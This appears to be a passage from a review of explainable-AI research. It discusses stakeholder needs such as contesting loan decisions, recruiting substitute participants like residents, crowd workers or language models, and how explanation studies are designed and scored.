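Contesting a decision (7 papers) and learning how one's data is used (6) are the rarest objectives, and both mainly concern people outside the organisation that runs the model. Suresh and colleagues add that these papers mostly argue on legal grounds that the need exists, and do not develop systems to meet it. The count of seven may be too high, because one entry under contesting is a remark, from a study of medical practitioners, about seeing things they don't completely agree with. A doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic tool can usually overrule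 it, which is closer to acting on an output than to appealing against a decision.

The papers mention tasks less often than objectives. The counts total 95 for objectives and 35 for tasks, so at least 23 of the 58 papers mention none of the five tasks. These papers give a reason for wanting explanations but not an operation that a study could test. Suresh and colleagues say that the goals of understanding and trust underlie almost everything they read, yet they count understanding in only 16 papers and trust in 26, presumably because the coders counted only explicit mentions.

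A more recent survey suggests similar priorities in practice. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Understanding patterns in data and increasing trust were each a goal for 58.8% of them, and debugging for 52.9%. Only three people (8.8%) mentioned regulatory compliance. The respondents were people who apply explanation methods, so the survey provides little evidence about what applicants or patients want.

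Moshkovitz and colleagues also had a language model classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 2% dealt with data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to the training examples that influenced it and could be one way to show people how a model has used their data. The 2% is approximate, since the classifications agreed with human answers in 88% of 25 spot checks, but with that error rate the language model is unlikely to have missed a large number of data attribution papers.

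### Contesting a loan refusal, step by step

The applicant in the mortgage case has to find grounds for an appeal. The table splits this goal into tasks and shows how a developer debugging the same model would use those tasks.

| Task | Applicant contesting the refusal | Developer debugging the model |
|---|---|---|
| See what information is used | Finds that the bank used her income from the year of her unpaid leave | Knows the list of inputs, but may check which year the income comes from |
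| See how factors influence the output | Finds out whether correcting the income could change the result | Looks for inputs that have more weight than they should |
| Judge one prediction's reliability | Asks whether the score means much for someone with one unusual year | Does the same for many past borrowers and compares the scores with what happened |
| Detect mistaken or discriminatory behaviour | Looks for signs that similar people in other districts got loans | Compares refusal rates between districts at the same income |
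| Know strengths and limits | Asks whether the model does badly on interrupted incomes | Decides which kinds of borrower need more training data |

Suresh and colleagues tie contesting to only two of these tasks: judging reliability and detecting mistaken or discriminatory behaviour. The other three follow from the details of this case. The applicant couldn't correct the income figure without knowing which one the bank had used, and correcting it wouldn't help her if income had no influence on the score.

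The developer can use all five tasks, although the first may take her only a minute. Both she and the applicant could discover that the model treats a year of unpaid leave as a permanent fall in income, which would be a ground for appeal to the applicant and a bug to the developer. But the applicant has only one decision to work from and must convince somebody at the bank, whereas the developer can run the model on thousands of cases and may only have to convince herself. An explanation that helps the developer detect discrimination could therefore be useless to the applicant for the same task.

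European law gives some idea of what an applicant should receive. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo et al., 2025) examines the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under which people subject to certain fully automated decisions can obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The regulation doesn't specify what an explanation must contain, but official guidance suggests telling people which categories of data went into the decision, why they are relevant, and how the resulting profile affects the decision. This information covers the first two rows of the table fairly well. For credit scores, the guidance also suggests telling applicants that the lender regularly tests its methods for fairness. That may reassure an applicant, but it doesn't help her detect discrimination in her own case.

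State and colleagues showed legal experts explanations of an automated credit decision and collected nine questionnaires and six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Whether they thought an explanation complied with the regulation depended closely on how well it would let people exercise their rights. They also discussed the conflict of interest between lender and applicant. The regulation gives trade secrets some protection, but official guidance says a lender can't use this as a reason to refuse information. The experts judged the explanations by whether an applicant could use them, which is the test the objective implies, though nine people are too few to settle what the law requires.

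The applicant may also have to work out which decision to contest. Cutter's *Explain Yourself* reports a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a credit score can itself count as a decision if a third party draws strongly on it. If the bank bought its score from another firm, she may need an explanation from that firm as well.

Even after completing all five tasks, she wouldn't know the procedure, including whom to write to and how soon to expect an answer. She would also lack a standard for judging what she had found. She might know that the postcode lowered her score, but not whether the bank was entitled to use it. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue that descriptions of how a system works are not enough for people in her position. They also need normative reasons, which explain why the decision is supposed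 to be right and affect whether people intend to accept or contest it.

"Justification" has a different meaning in TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC (ISO/IEC, 2025). There, a *rationale* identifies what actually affected the system's decision, while a *justification* gives information that would be sufficient for choosing that decision, whether or not the system relied on it. The bank could truthfully justify the refusal by saying that the applicant's income falls below its usual limit, even if her postcode had lowered her score the most. To contest the decision, she needs the rationale. A study of contesting should therefore report whether its participants received a rationale or a justification.

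### A counterfactual is a means to a task

Suresh and colleagues leave explanation methods out of the typology because a method is a way of carrying out a task. People sometimes say that applicants "need counterfactuals", but what an applicant can do with a counterfactual depends on which input changes. If she is told that she would have got the loan with $3,000 more income, she learns how one factor influences the output and could use that to decide what to do next. If she is told that she would have got it with the same income and a different postcode, that helps her to detect discrimination.

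She could also detect the discrimination without a counterfactual. A list of feature weights might show a large weight on the postcode, and a set of similar applicants from other districts might show that most of them got loans. Researchers can compare all three methods if they record the need as "detect discriminatory behaviour", but recording it as "needs a counterfactual" rules out the other two by definition.

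The distinction between a task and a method is harder to maintain in practice. One entry that the coders placed in the category of seeing how factors influence the output is about exploring counterfactuals and how changes to the data affect predictions. This describes a task almost entirely in terms of a method. Researchers can check their own descriptions by asking whether someone could achieve the same thing with a different kind of explanation. If not, they have probably described a method.

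### Persuasion and adoption

Persuading users and getting people to adopt a system are two needs that appeared in the 58 papers but did not fit the typology. Suresh and colleagues leave out persuasion because the company that deploys a system imposes it on the user, whereas the typology's objectives come from the stakeholders themselves. But the company is also a stakeholder, so the rule makes more sense if the typology covers only the needs of the person who receives the explanation. For example, a bank's explanations could serve the bank but harm applicants by persuading them to accept wrongful refusals.

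The coders did not apply this rule consistently. They included a paper about mechanisms for "steering" trust under building trust, along with another about trust as a route to adoption and continued use. Both sound more like the company's aims than the user's. Trust is the most common need they coded, and some of its 26 papers may be about a company's wish to be trusted.

Other researchers count persuasion as a proper objective. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, list persuasiveness, trustworthiness and simplicity among the goals an explanation can have. They recruited 166 people online to rate two kinds of explanation for a classifier that detects fake product reviews. One was a text written by a language model, and the other highlighted the words that had most influenced the classifier. Participants rated the texts higher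 for persuasiveness, understandability, satisfaction, perceived trust and support for decisions.

A more persuasive explanation helps the shopper only if the classifier is right, and it does more harm if the classifier mistakes a genuine review for a fake. One team measures persuasiveness as a success, but the March 2025 draft of ISO/IEC's specification lists "excessive persuasion" among its concerns and limitations. Researchers can still measure persuasion, provided they report it as the deployer's need and not as a benefit to participants.

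### Usage contexts and lists of questions

In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) give a shorter list of six usage contexts, which they describe as similar to the objectives of Suresh and colleagues. Four have close equivalents: model improvement, decision support, domain learning and model auditing. The fifth, adapting control, means adjusting a system to suit oneself and includes learning how one's data is used. The sixth is capability assessment, which Suresh and colleagues call knowing strengths and limits and class as a task. But finding out where a tool fails may be a new user's whole purpose in trying it, so the line between objectives and tasks is partly a matter of choice.

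Liao and colleagues leave out contesting because it happens after the immediate interaction with the system. None of the six contexts is named for justifying an action either. The list suits studies of people who use the system directly, but a researcher who starts from it could easily overlook people who only receive a letter about the result.

Unlike the original typology, the list is supported by evidence that needs affect which qualities matter in an explanation. Liao and colleagues asked 35 experts on explainability to rate the importance of 12 qualities in each context, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then asked 32 crowd workers with investing experience the same questions, leaving out the model improvement context. In the combined results, completeness scored 4.28 for auditing but only 3.34 for decision support. Comprehensibility scored 4.24 for capability assessment and 3.60 for auditing.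 An explanation that suits an auditor may therefore be too detailed for someone making a decision.

The experts each considered one of five applications, including loans and medical diagnosis. Their ratings varied significantly with the context but not with the application. The crowd workers and experts differed in how highly they rated some qualities overall. For example, the crowd workers rated personalisation 4.28 for capability assessment, while the experts rated it 3.63. But the way priorities changed from one context to another did not differ significantly between the two groups. This gives some support to describing needs separately from knowledge, since purpose seems to matter in a similar way whether or not people know the field.

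The support is modest. The 35 experts were spread over five applications, about seven for each, so a real difference between loans and diagnosis could easily have gone unnoticed. All the participants were also judging imagined situations, and they might value completeness less if they had to read a complete explanation.

Another approach is to list the questions people ask. The best-known example is the XAI Question Bank (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020), which groups questions under headings such as "why", "why not" and "what if". Questions are a natural way to collect needs, because participants can ask them without knowing technical terms. But researchers can't tell a participant's objective from the question alone. An applicant who asks "Why was I refused?" may want to appeal, to improve her chances next time, or to explain the result to her family. Some questions also come close to naming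 an explanation method. For example, "What if I earned more?" is almost a request for a counterfactual. Question lists therefore work best alongside a list of objectives.

### The official list

ISO/IEC TS 6254 has the closest thing to an official list. Its clause "Stakeholders' objectives" has a heading for each of ten roles: users, developers, product or service providers, platform providers, system integrators, data providers, evaluators, auditors, subjects and relevant authorities.

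Users, for example, want reassurance that the system's decisions are appropriate and will not cause harm. They want to be able to justify their own actions to other people and to understand a subject better. The typology of Suresh and colleagues also includes the last two needs. Reassurance resembles trust, but a person can feel reassured by a system that doesn't deserve trust.

The specification's examples show that a stakeholder's role is not enough to identify what they need. A judge has to decide whether to use a risk assessment tool for bail in upcoming cases. Later, the same judge wants to know how reliable the tool's score is in one case. The judge is a "user" both times, but the first question is about the tool's strengths and limits and the second is about a single prediction. ISO/IEC acknowledge that their stakeholder types overlap and are not comprehensive.

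The specification says that explanations for end users, such as loan applicants, can put comprehension and control ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings. This is reasonable if an applicant wants to know what to change before she applies again. It would be harmful if she wants to contest the refusal, because an explanation that leaves out her postcode on the grounds that she can't control it would hide her best argument. A study that follows the specification should therefore name the stakeholder's objective as well as their role.

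### What doctors and teachers wanted to do

*Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) starts from what people do with explanations. The researchers interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers for an average of 72 minutes each. The doctors imagined using an AI system to choose a patient's drug dosages, and the teachers imagined using one to place students in courses. Each participant thought aloud while looking at a picture of a suitable interface.

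Mansi and colleagues catalogued 60 actions from the transcripts. Thirteen are interactions with the AI system, such as requesting more information. Seventeen are external actions, such as consulting a colleague. The other thirty are "mental state actions", such as comparing an output with other knowledge or setting expectations. The catalogue links these actions to 12 categories of information, under four themes.

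| Theme | Categories of information |
|---|---|
| Model exposure | User variables; alternative outcomes with the model |
| Model creation | Model specification; AI creators' assumptions; data sourcing and use |
| User environment | Cross references; qualifications; other users' experiences; relationships with other users |
| User accountability | Pathways for system support; consequences for the user; consequences with other stakeholders |

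The first two themes overlap with the five tasks. User variables, for instance, connect the model's inputs with its output, and model specification includes figures on performance. The seven categories under the last two themes do not clearly fit any of the tasks. Participants wanted to check outputs against sources they already trusted, such as medical guidelines or state teaching standards. They asked who had built the system and who else had accepted or rejected its advice. One doctor said that a rejection by a pain specialist would count for more than one by a junior resident. Participants also wanted to know how to report a problem and how long a reply would take. One teacher would lose faith in a system if a correction took a whole semester.

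Cross references came up more often than any other category. If that holds more widely, the information people most want alongside an AI output is not about the model. Suresh and colleagues built their typology mainly from research on explaining models, so they could easily have missed this need. But the interface used in the interviews included a search bar that led to research papers and standards, and participants were bound to talk about it. The sample also included no patients or students, who might care more about consequences and ways to complain.

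The counts of actions should also be interpreted cautiously. Mansi and colleagues recorded 2,190 mental state actions, compared with 270 external actions and 200 interactions with the system. This suggests that logging only clicks and final decisions will miss most of an explanation's effects. However, people thinking aloud about a picture have few opportunities to do anything except think. Some actions are also too general to distinguish between kinds of information. "Recognize potential choices" is among the common actions for at least five of the 12 categories, so an increase in it would not show which information had helped.

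The catalogue works better as an addition to the typology than as a replacement. "Consult another person about a decision" describes what a doctor does, but she might do it to check a dose, to justify one or to object to one, and the objective specifies which. The catalogue adds, under pathways for system support, the procedural information that the applicant still lacked after completing all five tasks.

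### Needs of people who use or audit language models

Suresh and colleagues published their typology in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot based on a large language model. The more recent studies don't directly examine what stakeholders need from explanations of these models. Mansi and colleagues asked about systems that make recommendations, Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed people who apply explanation methods, and Naveed and colleagues used a language model only to explain another model's output. These studies still suggest some needs that the typology probably lacks, although interviews with people who use or audit language models could change the list.

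The clearest candidate is judging the explanation itself. All five tasks are about the model, on the assumption that the explanation is a separate and fairly dependable source. But when a language model writes its own explanation, that explanation is another output that may be wrong. Naveed and colleagues warn that free-form text can leave out critical cues or persuade people too strongly. In TS 6254's terms, a fluent answer to "Why did you say that?" might be a justification but not a rationale. People wanted to know an explanation's limits even before chatbots were common. In the surveys by Liao and colleagues, openness about those limits came second of 12 qualities in the combined ratings, behind faithfulness to the model.

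Judging reliability also becomes more complicated when an output contains many claims. A loan officer can accept or reject a credit score because it is a single prediction. A page of medical advice may contain ten claims, two of them wrong, and a patient with only an overall judgement of the page would not know which two to ignore. She has to check each claim, probably against other sources, so the cross references that doctors and teachers asked for may matter even more here.

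Users of language models can also change the output by rewording a request or adding instructions. To do this, they need to know which parts of their wording led to the result. The usage context "adapting control" covers this need better than any of the seven objectives. Debugging is the closest objective, but a user who rewrites a prompt is not trying to repair the model for anyone else.

Auditors still check compliance and look for discriminatory behaviour, so the existing objectives and most of the tasks apply to them. They will find it harder to see what information a language model uses. An auditor of the mortgage model can ask for a list of inputs, but a language model's answer may depend on the prompt, retrieved documents and an enormous body of training text, which may include the writing of people who never agreed to its use. Those people have an interest in learning how the model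 uses their data, an objective that was already the rarest in the 58 papers.

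## Recruiting participants and judging substitutes

Researchers often can't recruit the people an interpretability system is meant for. Doctors are busy, and a bank is unlikely to share a list of the loan applicants it has rejected. Many studies therefore replace the intended stakeholders with *substitute participants*, which the literature calls proxies. Whether the results hold for doctors or loan applicants depends on what the substitutes have in common with them.

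Suresh and colleagues observe that researchers have little principled guidance on recruiting people with specific expertise, and think this is partly why studies with domain experts remain rare. They suggest using their account of knowledge to define the participant pool and decide in which respects a substitute is acceptable. For example, researchers who can't find enough doctors to test a diagnostic tool might recruit residents (doctors still training in a specialty) or medical students, who share the doctors' formal knowledge of medicine. They also give the example of a study of explanations for loan decisions, whose results may not carry over to real applicants if the participants lack similar personal knowledge of the milieu.

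### From a profile to a sample

These examples suggest a procedure in which the researcher writes down the target stakeholder's knowledge profile, marks the parts that the study's task draws on, recruits people who share those parts, and reports the parts of the profile that they lack.

In a hypothetical study of the hospital tool that predicts which patients will return within a month, the target stakeholders are physicians, the task is to judge whether a single prediction is reliable, and the available substitutes are final-year medical students. The entries below are invented.

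| Physician's knowledge | Does the task draw on it? | Do the students share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data domain, formal: theory of diseases and treatments | Yes | Mostly |
| Data domain, instrumental: examining patients and reading their records | Yes | Partly, from placements |
| Data domain, personal: memories of patients who came back | Probably | Hardly at all |
| Machine learning, instrumental: a year of using the tool | Perhaps | No |
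| Milieu, personal: the pressure to free beds | Only if the study also asks whether to discharge the patient | No |

The middle column is the hardest to fill in because physicians may not be able to put the personal knowledge they rely on into words. A small pilot in which a few physicians think aloud while judging predictions would help. If they keep comparing the patient with earlier patients, the task draws on memories that students don't have, so students are poor substitutes.

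For the loan study, an online worker who imagines a refusal is a weak substitute for the applicant whose parents were refused a mortgage in the same street. The researcher can cheaply find better substitutes by asking people whether a lender has ever turned them down and inviting only those who say yes. They will still differ from the applicant in other ways. For example, none of them may live in a district that lenders once avoided.

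Substitutes may also know things that the target group doesn't. Online workers treated as ordinary members of the public may be programmers who have seen charts of feature weights before. In *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman reviewed 220 user studies published between 2012 and July 2022. In 152 of them, the researchers presented all their participants as lay users. For 107 of these, the review found no evidence that anyone had asked about a background in computing or AI, so readers can't tell how many of the "lay users" were technically trained. Yet 84 of the 107 drew conclusions about users or people in general. A single broad sentence was enough to count, so some of the 84 may have been more careful elsewhere.

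Peters and Carman recommend that researchers report relevant background, state how far their results generalise, and use the past tense, so that "people prefer" becomes "participants preferred". The past tense is more honest, but readers still don't learn from it who the participants were. It would be more useful to say that the study tested final-year medical students, who share physicians' formal knowledge but have hardly ever decided when to send a patient home.

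### What a substitute has to share

Sharing the marked parts of a profile makes a substitute plausible, but it doesn't guarantee the right result. User studies usually estimate an effect, such as how many more correct decisions people make with an explanation than without one. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the shares of the target group that have each knowledge profile, and let e₁, e₂ and so on be the average effect among people with that profile. The average effect in the target group is then

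E(target) = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₙeₙ

The substitutes have their own shares, q₁, q₂ and so on. If people with the same profile respond in the same way in both groups, the error from using substitutes is

E(substitutes) − E(target) = (q₁ − p₁)e₁ + (q₂ − p₂)e₂ + … + (qₙ − pₙ)eₙ

The error is zero if both groups have the same mix of profiles or if the explanation has the same effect in every profile. Otherwise, it is zero only if the differences happen to cancel out. Substitutes generally have a different mix, so a researcher who tests students in place of doctors is assuming that the explanation helps both groups equally.

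In a hypothetical example, an explanation raises diagnostic accuracy by 8 percentage points among residents and by 1 point among specialists. At a hospital where 80% of the doctors are specialists and 20% are residents, the average effect is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.4 points. A study that tested only residents would report 8 points, more than three times the benefit the hospital would get.

The residents in this example share the specialists' formal knowledge, so they are acceptable substitutes under the rule about medical students. They fail as substitutes because the effect depends on knowledge they lack. This could easily happen in practice, since an explanation may help a resident by pointing out something a specialist already knows from experience. The rule is safe only where the missing knowledge doesn't change the effect, and you can't tell that from the profile alone.

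Substitute participants can be less skilled than the people they stand in for and still show the same effect. If explanations raised specialists' accuracy from 85% to 89% and residents' from 70% to 74%, the residents would be good substitutes for measuring the gain. If the study only compares two explanation methods, it may be enough that both groups do better with the same method.

A researcher who can recruit some specialists should test both groups and weight the results by each group's share at the hospital. In the example, the plain average of two equal-sized groups would be 4.5 points, but weighting the two effects by 20% and 80% gives the correct 2.4. The study needs enough specialists to estimate the effect for them with some precision.

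The researcher can work out how wrong the assumption would have to be to change the conclusion, even without recruiting any specialists. The residents contribute 1.6 points to the hospital's average, so the overall effect stays positive unless the explanation lowers specialists' accuracy by more than 2 points. Readers can then judge whether such harm is likely, which is more useful than a general warning that residents are not specialists.

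The formula also assumes that people with the same profile respond alike inside and outside the study. A resident may read every explanation when judging ten study cases on a quiet afternoon but ignore them all on a night shift. Matching participants on knowledge doesn't remove that difference.

### Twelve dermatology experts and 104 card players

To test the assumption, researchers would give experts and lay people the same task, with and without explanations, and compare how much each group gained from the explanations. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) did part of this in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. They ran an expert study and a lay study with the same kind of model, a *concept bottleneck model*. This kind of model first predicts features that people have names for, called concepts, and then bases its answer on them. For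 a photograph of skin, the concepts include "plaque" and "scale". Participants could move a slider to change a concept, and the model updated its answer.

| | Expert study | Lay study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 doctors, consultants or trainees with expertise in dermatology | 104 people, mostly university staff and students |
| Task | Diagnose 10 images each, as melanoma or a harmless growth | Play 15 games of Blackjack, the first without the model |
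| Model's accuracy | 70% on the images in the study | 98.9% or 81.3% in testing, depending on the group |
| Explanations | Concepts with sliders; half also saw saliency maps, which highlight influential parts of the image | None, concepts only, concepts with sliders, or concepts with sliders and saliency maps |
| Group without explanations | No | Yes |

Furby and colleagues acknowledge that 12 experts is a small sample and say they ran the larger lay study to address this. They therefore used the card players partly as substitutes for dermatologists, although the card players did a different task with different models.

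The main comparison is how often participants chose the same answer as the model. Participants used the sliders on 32 of the 120 skin images and on 60 moves in the card games. The table compares the decisions where they used the sliders with the rest.

| Agreement with the model | Experts, edited | Experts, not edited | Lay people, edited | Lay people, not edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With its original answer | 65.6% | 81.8% | 76.7% | 77.1% |
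| With its original answer or any answer after an edit | 78.1% | 81.8% | 86.7% | 77.1% |

Furby and colleagues emphasise the second row. Editing was associated with less agreement among experts and more among lay people, so using the card players' results to predict the dermatologists' would have got the direction wrong. Furby and colleagues suggest that experts treated the model as a second opinion, whereas lay people may have followed it when unsure.

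That explanation is plausible, but the figures support it only weakly. The 3.7-point gap among experts is about one image. If they had agreed with the model on one more of the 32, the figure would have been 81.3%, almost the same as for unedited images. The second row also favors edited decisions, because every edit can produce another answer for the participant to agree with. The whole increase among lay people comes from these later answers.

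In the first row, the experts' gap is much larger, and the difference was significant in a one-tailed test (p = 0.03). But participants chose when to edit. Experts who doubted the model's diagnosis had a reason both to use the sliders and to reject the diagnosis, so the gap may reflect doubts they had before editing.

The results for accuracy are even harder to compare. Among lay people with the better model, those who saw concepts without sliders got 91.0% of moves right, against 84.6% for those who saw no explanation. With the worse model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. The formula uses differences like these, 6.4 and 3.3 points, between people with and without an explanation. The expert study has no equivalent, because every expert saw concepts and had sliders. Experts who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time and those who didn't were right 78.0% of the time, but that difference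 doesn't measure the effect of seeing an explanation.

Some behaviour carried over. In both studies, people edited less over time, except that the card players kept correcting concepts the model had got wrong. Participants with saliency maps also tended to use the sliders more to explore how the model reacted than to correct it. So lay people may be adequate for studying how people use an interface, even if they are unsuitable for estimating how much it helps a dermatologist. A better test would give consultants and trainees the same images, with and without concepts. The expert study included trainees, but with only 12 participants there was little point in separating the two groups.

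### Other comparisons of experts and novices

Medicine has more direct evidence that the effect varies with experience. According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), Gaube and colleagues (2023) found that less experienced clinicians benefited most from AI explanations, judged by both their performance and their own opinion, while experts showed no significant gain. The invented example has the same pattern, with residents gaining much more than specialists. The finding counts against using medical students as substitutes for senior doctors when studying how much an explanation helps. It doesn't rule out a small gain among experts, but juniors would still be misleading substitutes if there were one.

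Studies should also describe participants' experience more exactly. A cardiologist with 20 years of practice may be close to a beginner at reading chest X-rays. She shares the radiologist's general medical education, but her extensive instrumental and personal knowledge is of a different part of medicine. A study that recruits "senior physicians" could include people who respond to an explanation as juniors do. Researchers who recruit doctors from outside the specialty should record how many images of the relevant kind each one has read, as well as years in practice.

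Knowledge of computing seems to matter too. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2020) describes studies in which people watched an AI system play the video game *Frogger* and explain its moves in ordinary language. Participants familiar with the technical side of computing perceived the explanations differently from those who were not, especially in how understandable they found them and how confident they were in the system. This was a hint drawn from participants' written comments and reported without figures. Ehsan and Riedl proposed following it up by giving the same explanation to two related groups, such as the engineers of a self-driving car and its passengers.

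Later work supports the hint. Peters and Carman cite three studies, including *The Who in Explainable AI* by Ehsan and colleagues, for the claim that people with a background in AI or computing respond differently to explanations. But this doesn't always rule them out as substitutes. If programmers rate every explanation one point higher than other people do, the difference between two methods' ratings stays the same, so programmers can still stand in for other people in a comparison of those methods.

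In the survey by Liao and colleagues, another of the three studies, crowd workers and experts rated some qualities of explanations differently, but their priorities changed in broadly similar ways from one purpose to another. Researchers might therefore be able to use crowd workers to learn which qualities matter more to an auditor than to a decision-maker, but not to learn how much experts value each quality.

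Researchers don't yet know enough to say in advance which characteristics will matter. Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, report that earlier studies had linked gender and education to people's trust and to the explanations they preferred, but describe understanding of these links as limited. Until that changes, the safest course is to include at least a few members of the target group in every study that relies on substitutes. Very different responses from the two groups would be a warning that the substitutes are a poor match, while similar responses would be weak evidence that they are adequate.

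### Language models as simulated participants

A newer kind of substitute is a language model that plays the part of a stakeholder. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rate explanations as a machine learning developer, a data scientist, a manager and an end user. The instructions for each role were two or three sentences long. The end user, for example, had no technical background and wanted a simple explanation to help decide whether to trust the result. The model rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, such as clarity and actionability (how much the explanation helps someone take the right next step). It produced 17,252 sets of ratings in total.

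To check these ratings, Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recruited 48 people through the participant-recruitment website Prolific. Each person rated six explanations of predictions about whether a telephone customer would cancel. The main comparison used the four text-only explanations. Each was rated on eight qualities, giving 32 pairs of average ratings, one from people and one from the language model. The rank correlation was 0.693, where 1 would mean that both put the 32 combinations in the same order. The model's ratings differed from the human ones by 0.87 points on average.

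This is strong agreement overall, but it could arise even if the model were poor at telling good explanations from bad ones. If people and the model both give high marks for clarity and low marks for transparency, whatever the explanation, the correlation across all 32 pairs will be high. A researcher who wants to choose between explanations needs agreement within each quality. That agreement ranges from 1.0 for simplicity and transparency, through 0.389 for clarity, to −0.894 for actionability. Each figure rests on only four explanations, so none is reliable, but for actionability the model ranked the four almost in reverse order to the human participants.

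The reversal may have to do with counterfactuals, which the model rated highest for actionability in the main experiment. In the example from Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues, a counterfactual for one customer raises the total charges from about 221 to 8,285. It is hard to see what a person would do with such a suggestion.

The human check also doesn't test whether the model can represent different stakeholders, because it averaged the model's ratings over all four roles and didn't divide the 48 participants into developers, managers and so on. The model's ratings varied a lot by role and were generally lowest for the end user. But the instructions had already described the end user as having no technical background, so the lower ratings for simplicity show that the model followed its instructions. Real end users might rate the explanations quite differently.

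Under the formula, a simulated participant has to show the same effect as real people with the same profile. A longer description could include more of the profile, but the model would have to invent the rest. This is a particular problem for personal knowledge. A model told to play a refused applicant may produce a convincing memory of a refusal, but it will be based on the memories such people describe in its training text. The real applicant knew about her year of unpaid leave, which nobody would have thought to put in the instructions.

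Simulated ratings are also no substitute for observed performance. If a language model playing a loan applicant spots an error in an explanation, real applicants may still miss it. Researchers would have to check that the model also misses the errors that applicants miss.

Other studies have compared language models with human judges on text summaries, explanations of recommendations and feedback to students. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues report that these studies found moderate to strong correlations, which depended on the model and the wording of the instructions. They repeated part of their own evaluation with two other language models and found broadly similar patterns. But language models could share the same mistakes, so agreement among them doesn't show that any of them agrees with people.

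Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues want to use the ratings to screen many explanations and choose which ones to test with people, rather than to replace human participants. That is reasonable for the qualities on which the model's ratings match people's. But on the present evidence, screening for actionability could discard the explanations that people find most useful.

Simulation also saves the least where the evidence for it is best. The 48 participants in the human check each received £6.50 for 20 to 30 minutes, a total of £312. Simulation would save far more in a study of surgeons or refused applicants, but researchers can't rely on it there until they have recruited enough surgeons or applicants to check the results.

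### Who decides what counts as an error

So far, affected people have been participants whose responses researchers measure. Suresh and colleagues argue that these people should also help design systems and define what counts as a mistake. They draw on participatory action research, in which local people notice errors quickly because they live with the consequences, while researchers may never find out that they were wrong. Suresh and colleagues also draw on feminist standpoint theory, which holds that what people know depends on their position in society. On this view, people in different positions may disagree about whether something is an error.

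The mortgage case shows how this could distort a user study. Suppose participants have to pick out faulty refusals, and the researchers mark their answers using the bank's data on who would have repaid. The activist flags a refusal because the model relied heavily on the postcode. If the data suggest that this applicant would have defaulted, the researchers record a false alarm, even though the refusal was faulty by the activist's standard. The researchers would then report that the explanation failed to help activists detect errors, when they and the activist were counting different things as errors.

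The applicant might use a third standard. She complains that the bank used her income from an unusual year, and she could reasonably call that an error even if the correct figure would also have led to a refusal. A researcher who had consulted her while designing the task would know to record this as a separate kind of mistake.

The case for participation is strongest where the standard involves a judgement about fairness or about which harms matter most, because the researchers' own standard is then a judgement too. The case is weaker for factual questions. Whether a mole is a melanoma doesn't depend on the patient's values, and a biopsy is better evidence than people's opinions. Affected people also disagree with one another. Some applicants might want the bank to ignore postcodes completely, while others might accept them if they improved predictions, so consulting three applicants doesn't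 establish what applicants in general think.

One practical solution is to score participants' answers in two ways, reporting how often they found predictions that turned out to be wrong and, separately, how often they found decisions that a panel of affected people considered unacceptable. Readers could then see whether an explanation helps with the first but not the second. Panel members should not later take part in the experiment, since they would have helped to write the answer key.

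Suresh and colleagues also suggest that research teams apply the framework to themselves. Four computer scientists who fill in their team's knowledge profile will probably have little to enter under personal knowledge of the milieu, and can use that gap to decide whom to invite. Suresh and colleagues support this suggestion with interest convergence, the idea from critical race theory that people in power tend to support goals that also serve their own interests. A bank that designs the study alone may therefore never ask whether the explanation makes the bank's decisions easier to overturn.

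### What it costs to recruit the right people

Even studies that recruit experts tend to have few of them. Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts*, surveyed 42 studies published from 2018 to 2023 in which medical practitioners evaluated explanations. Most had no more than ten participants, which Babakov and colleagues attribute to doctors' heavy workloads. In 38 of the papers, the researchers did not discuss payment. Of the other four studies, two used volunteers, one offered co-authorship, and one stated a payment amount. A team planning its own study therefore has almost nothing to base a budget on. Readers also can't tell whether participants had a stake in the result, as a doctor who becomes a co-author presumably does.

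Involving people in the design takes longer than hiring them for an hour. Ehsan and Riedl, who were working with teams of radiologists, say that researchers have to engage with such communities on the communities' terms and timetable. This also costs money, can delay publication, and needs support at several levels of the organisations involved. A hospital can give permission on behalf of its staff, but refused applicants have no such organisation. Researchers may have to recruit them through advice centres or campaign groups, whose members are probably more likely than other applicants to contest a decision.

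Taking part can also burden participants. An applicant may have to miss work and describe a refusal that still upsets her, and she might fear that the bank will hear what she said. Researchers should budget for fair payment and travel, and tell participants who will see their answers.

A team with limited money could divide the work. A small group of affected people would help choose the task and decide what counts as an error. A large group of substitutes would provide most of the measurements, and a smaller sample from the target group would do the same task to check whether the effect is similar. In the hospital example, if an explanation helps residents much more than specialists, even 20 specialists might be enough to show the difference.

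## Choosing the task and the comparison

Once a team knows whom it can recruit, it has to make two choices that can each change the study's result: what participants will do with the explanations, and what to compare the explanations with.

### Tasks for methods, objectives for systems

Suresh and colleagues offer a rule based on their levels of need. Similar explanation methods, such as two ways of producing saliency maps, should be compared on a single task. Because everyone in the study can do the same task, researchers can randomly assign people to a method and count correct answers. Larger interpretability systems, with several displays and ways to query the model, should be compared on an objective such as debugging. Users of two different systems will take different steps towards that objective, so there is no common task to score, and the results will come mostly from watching people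 work and talking to them.

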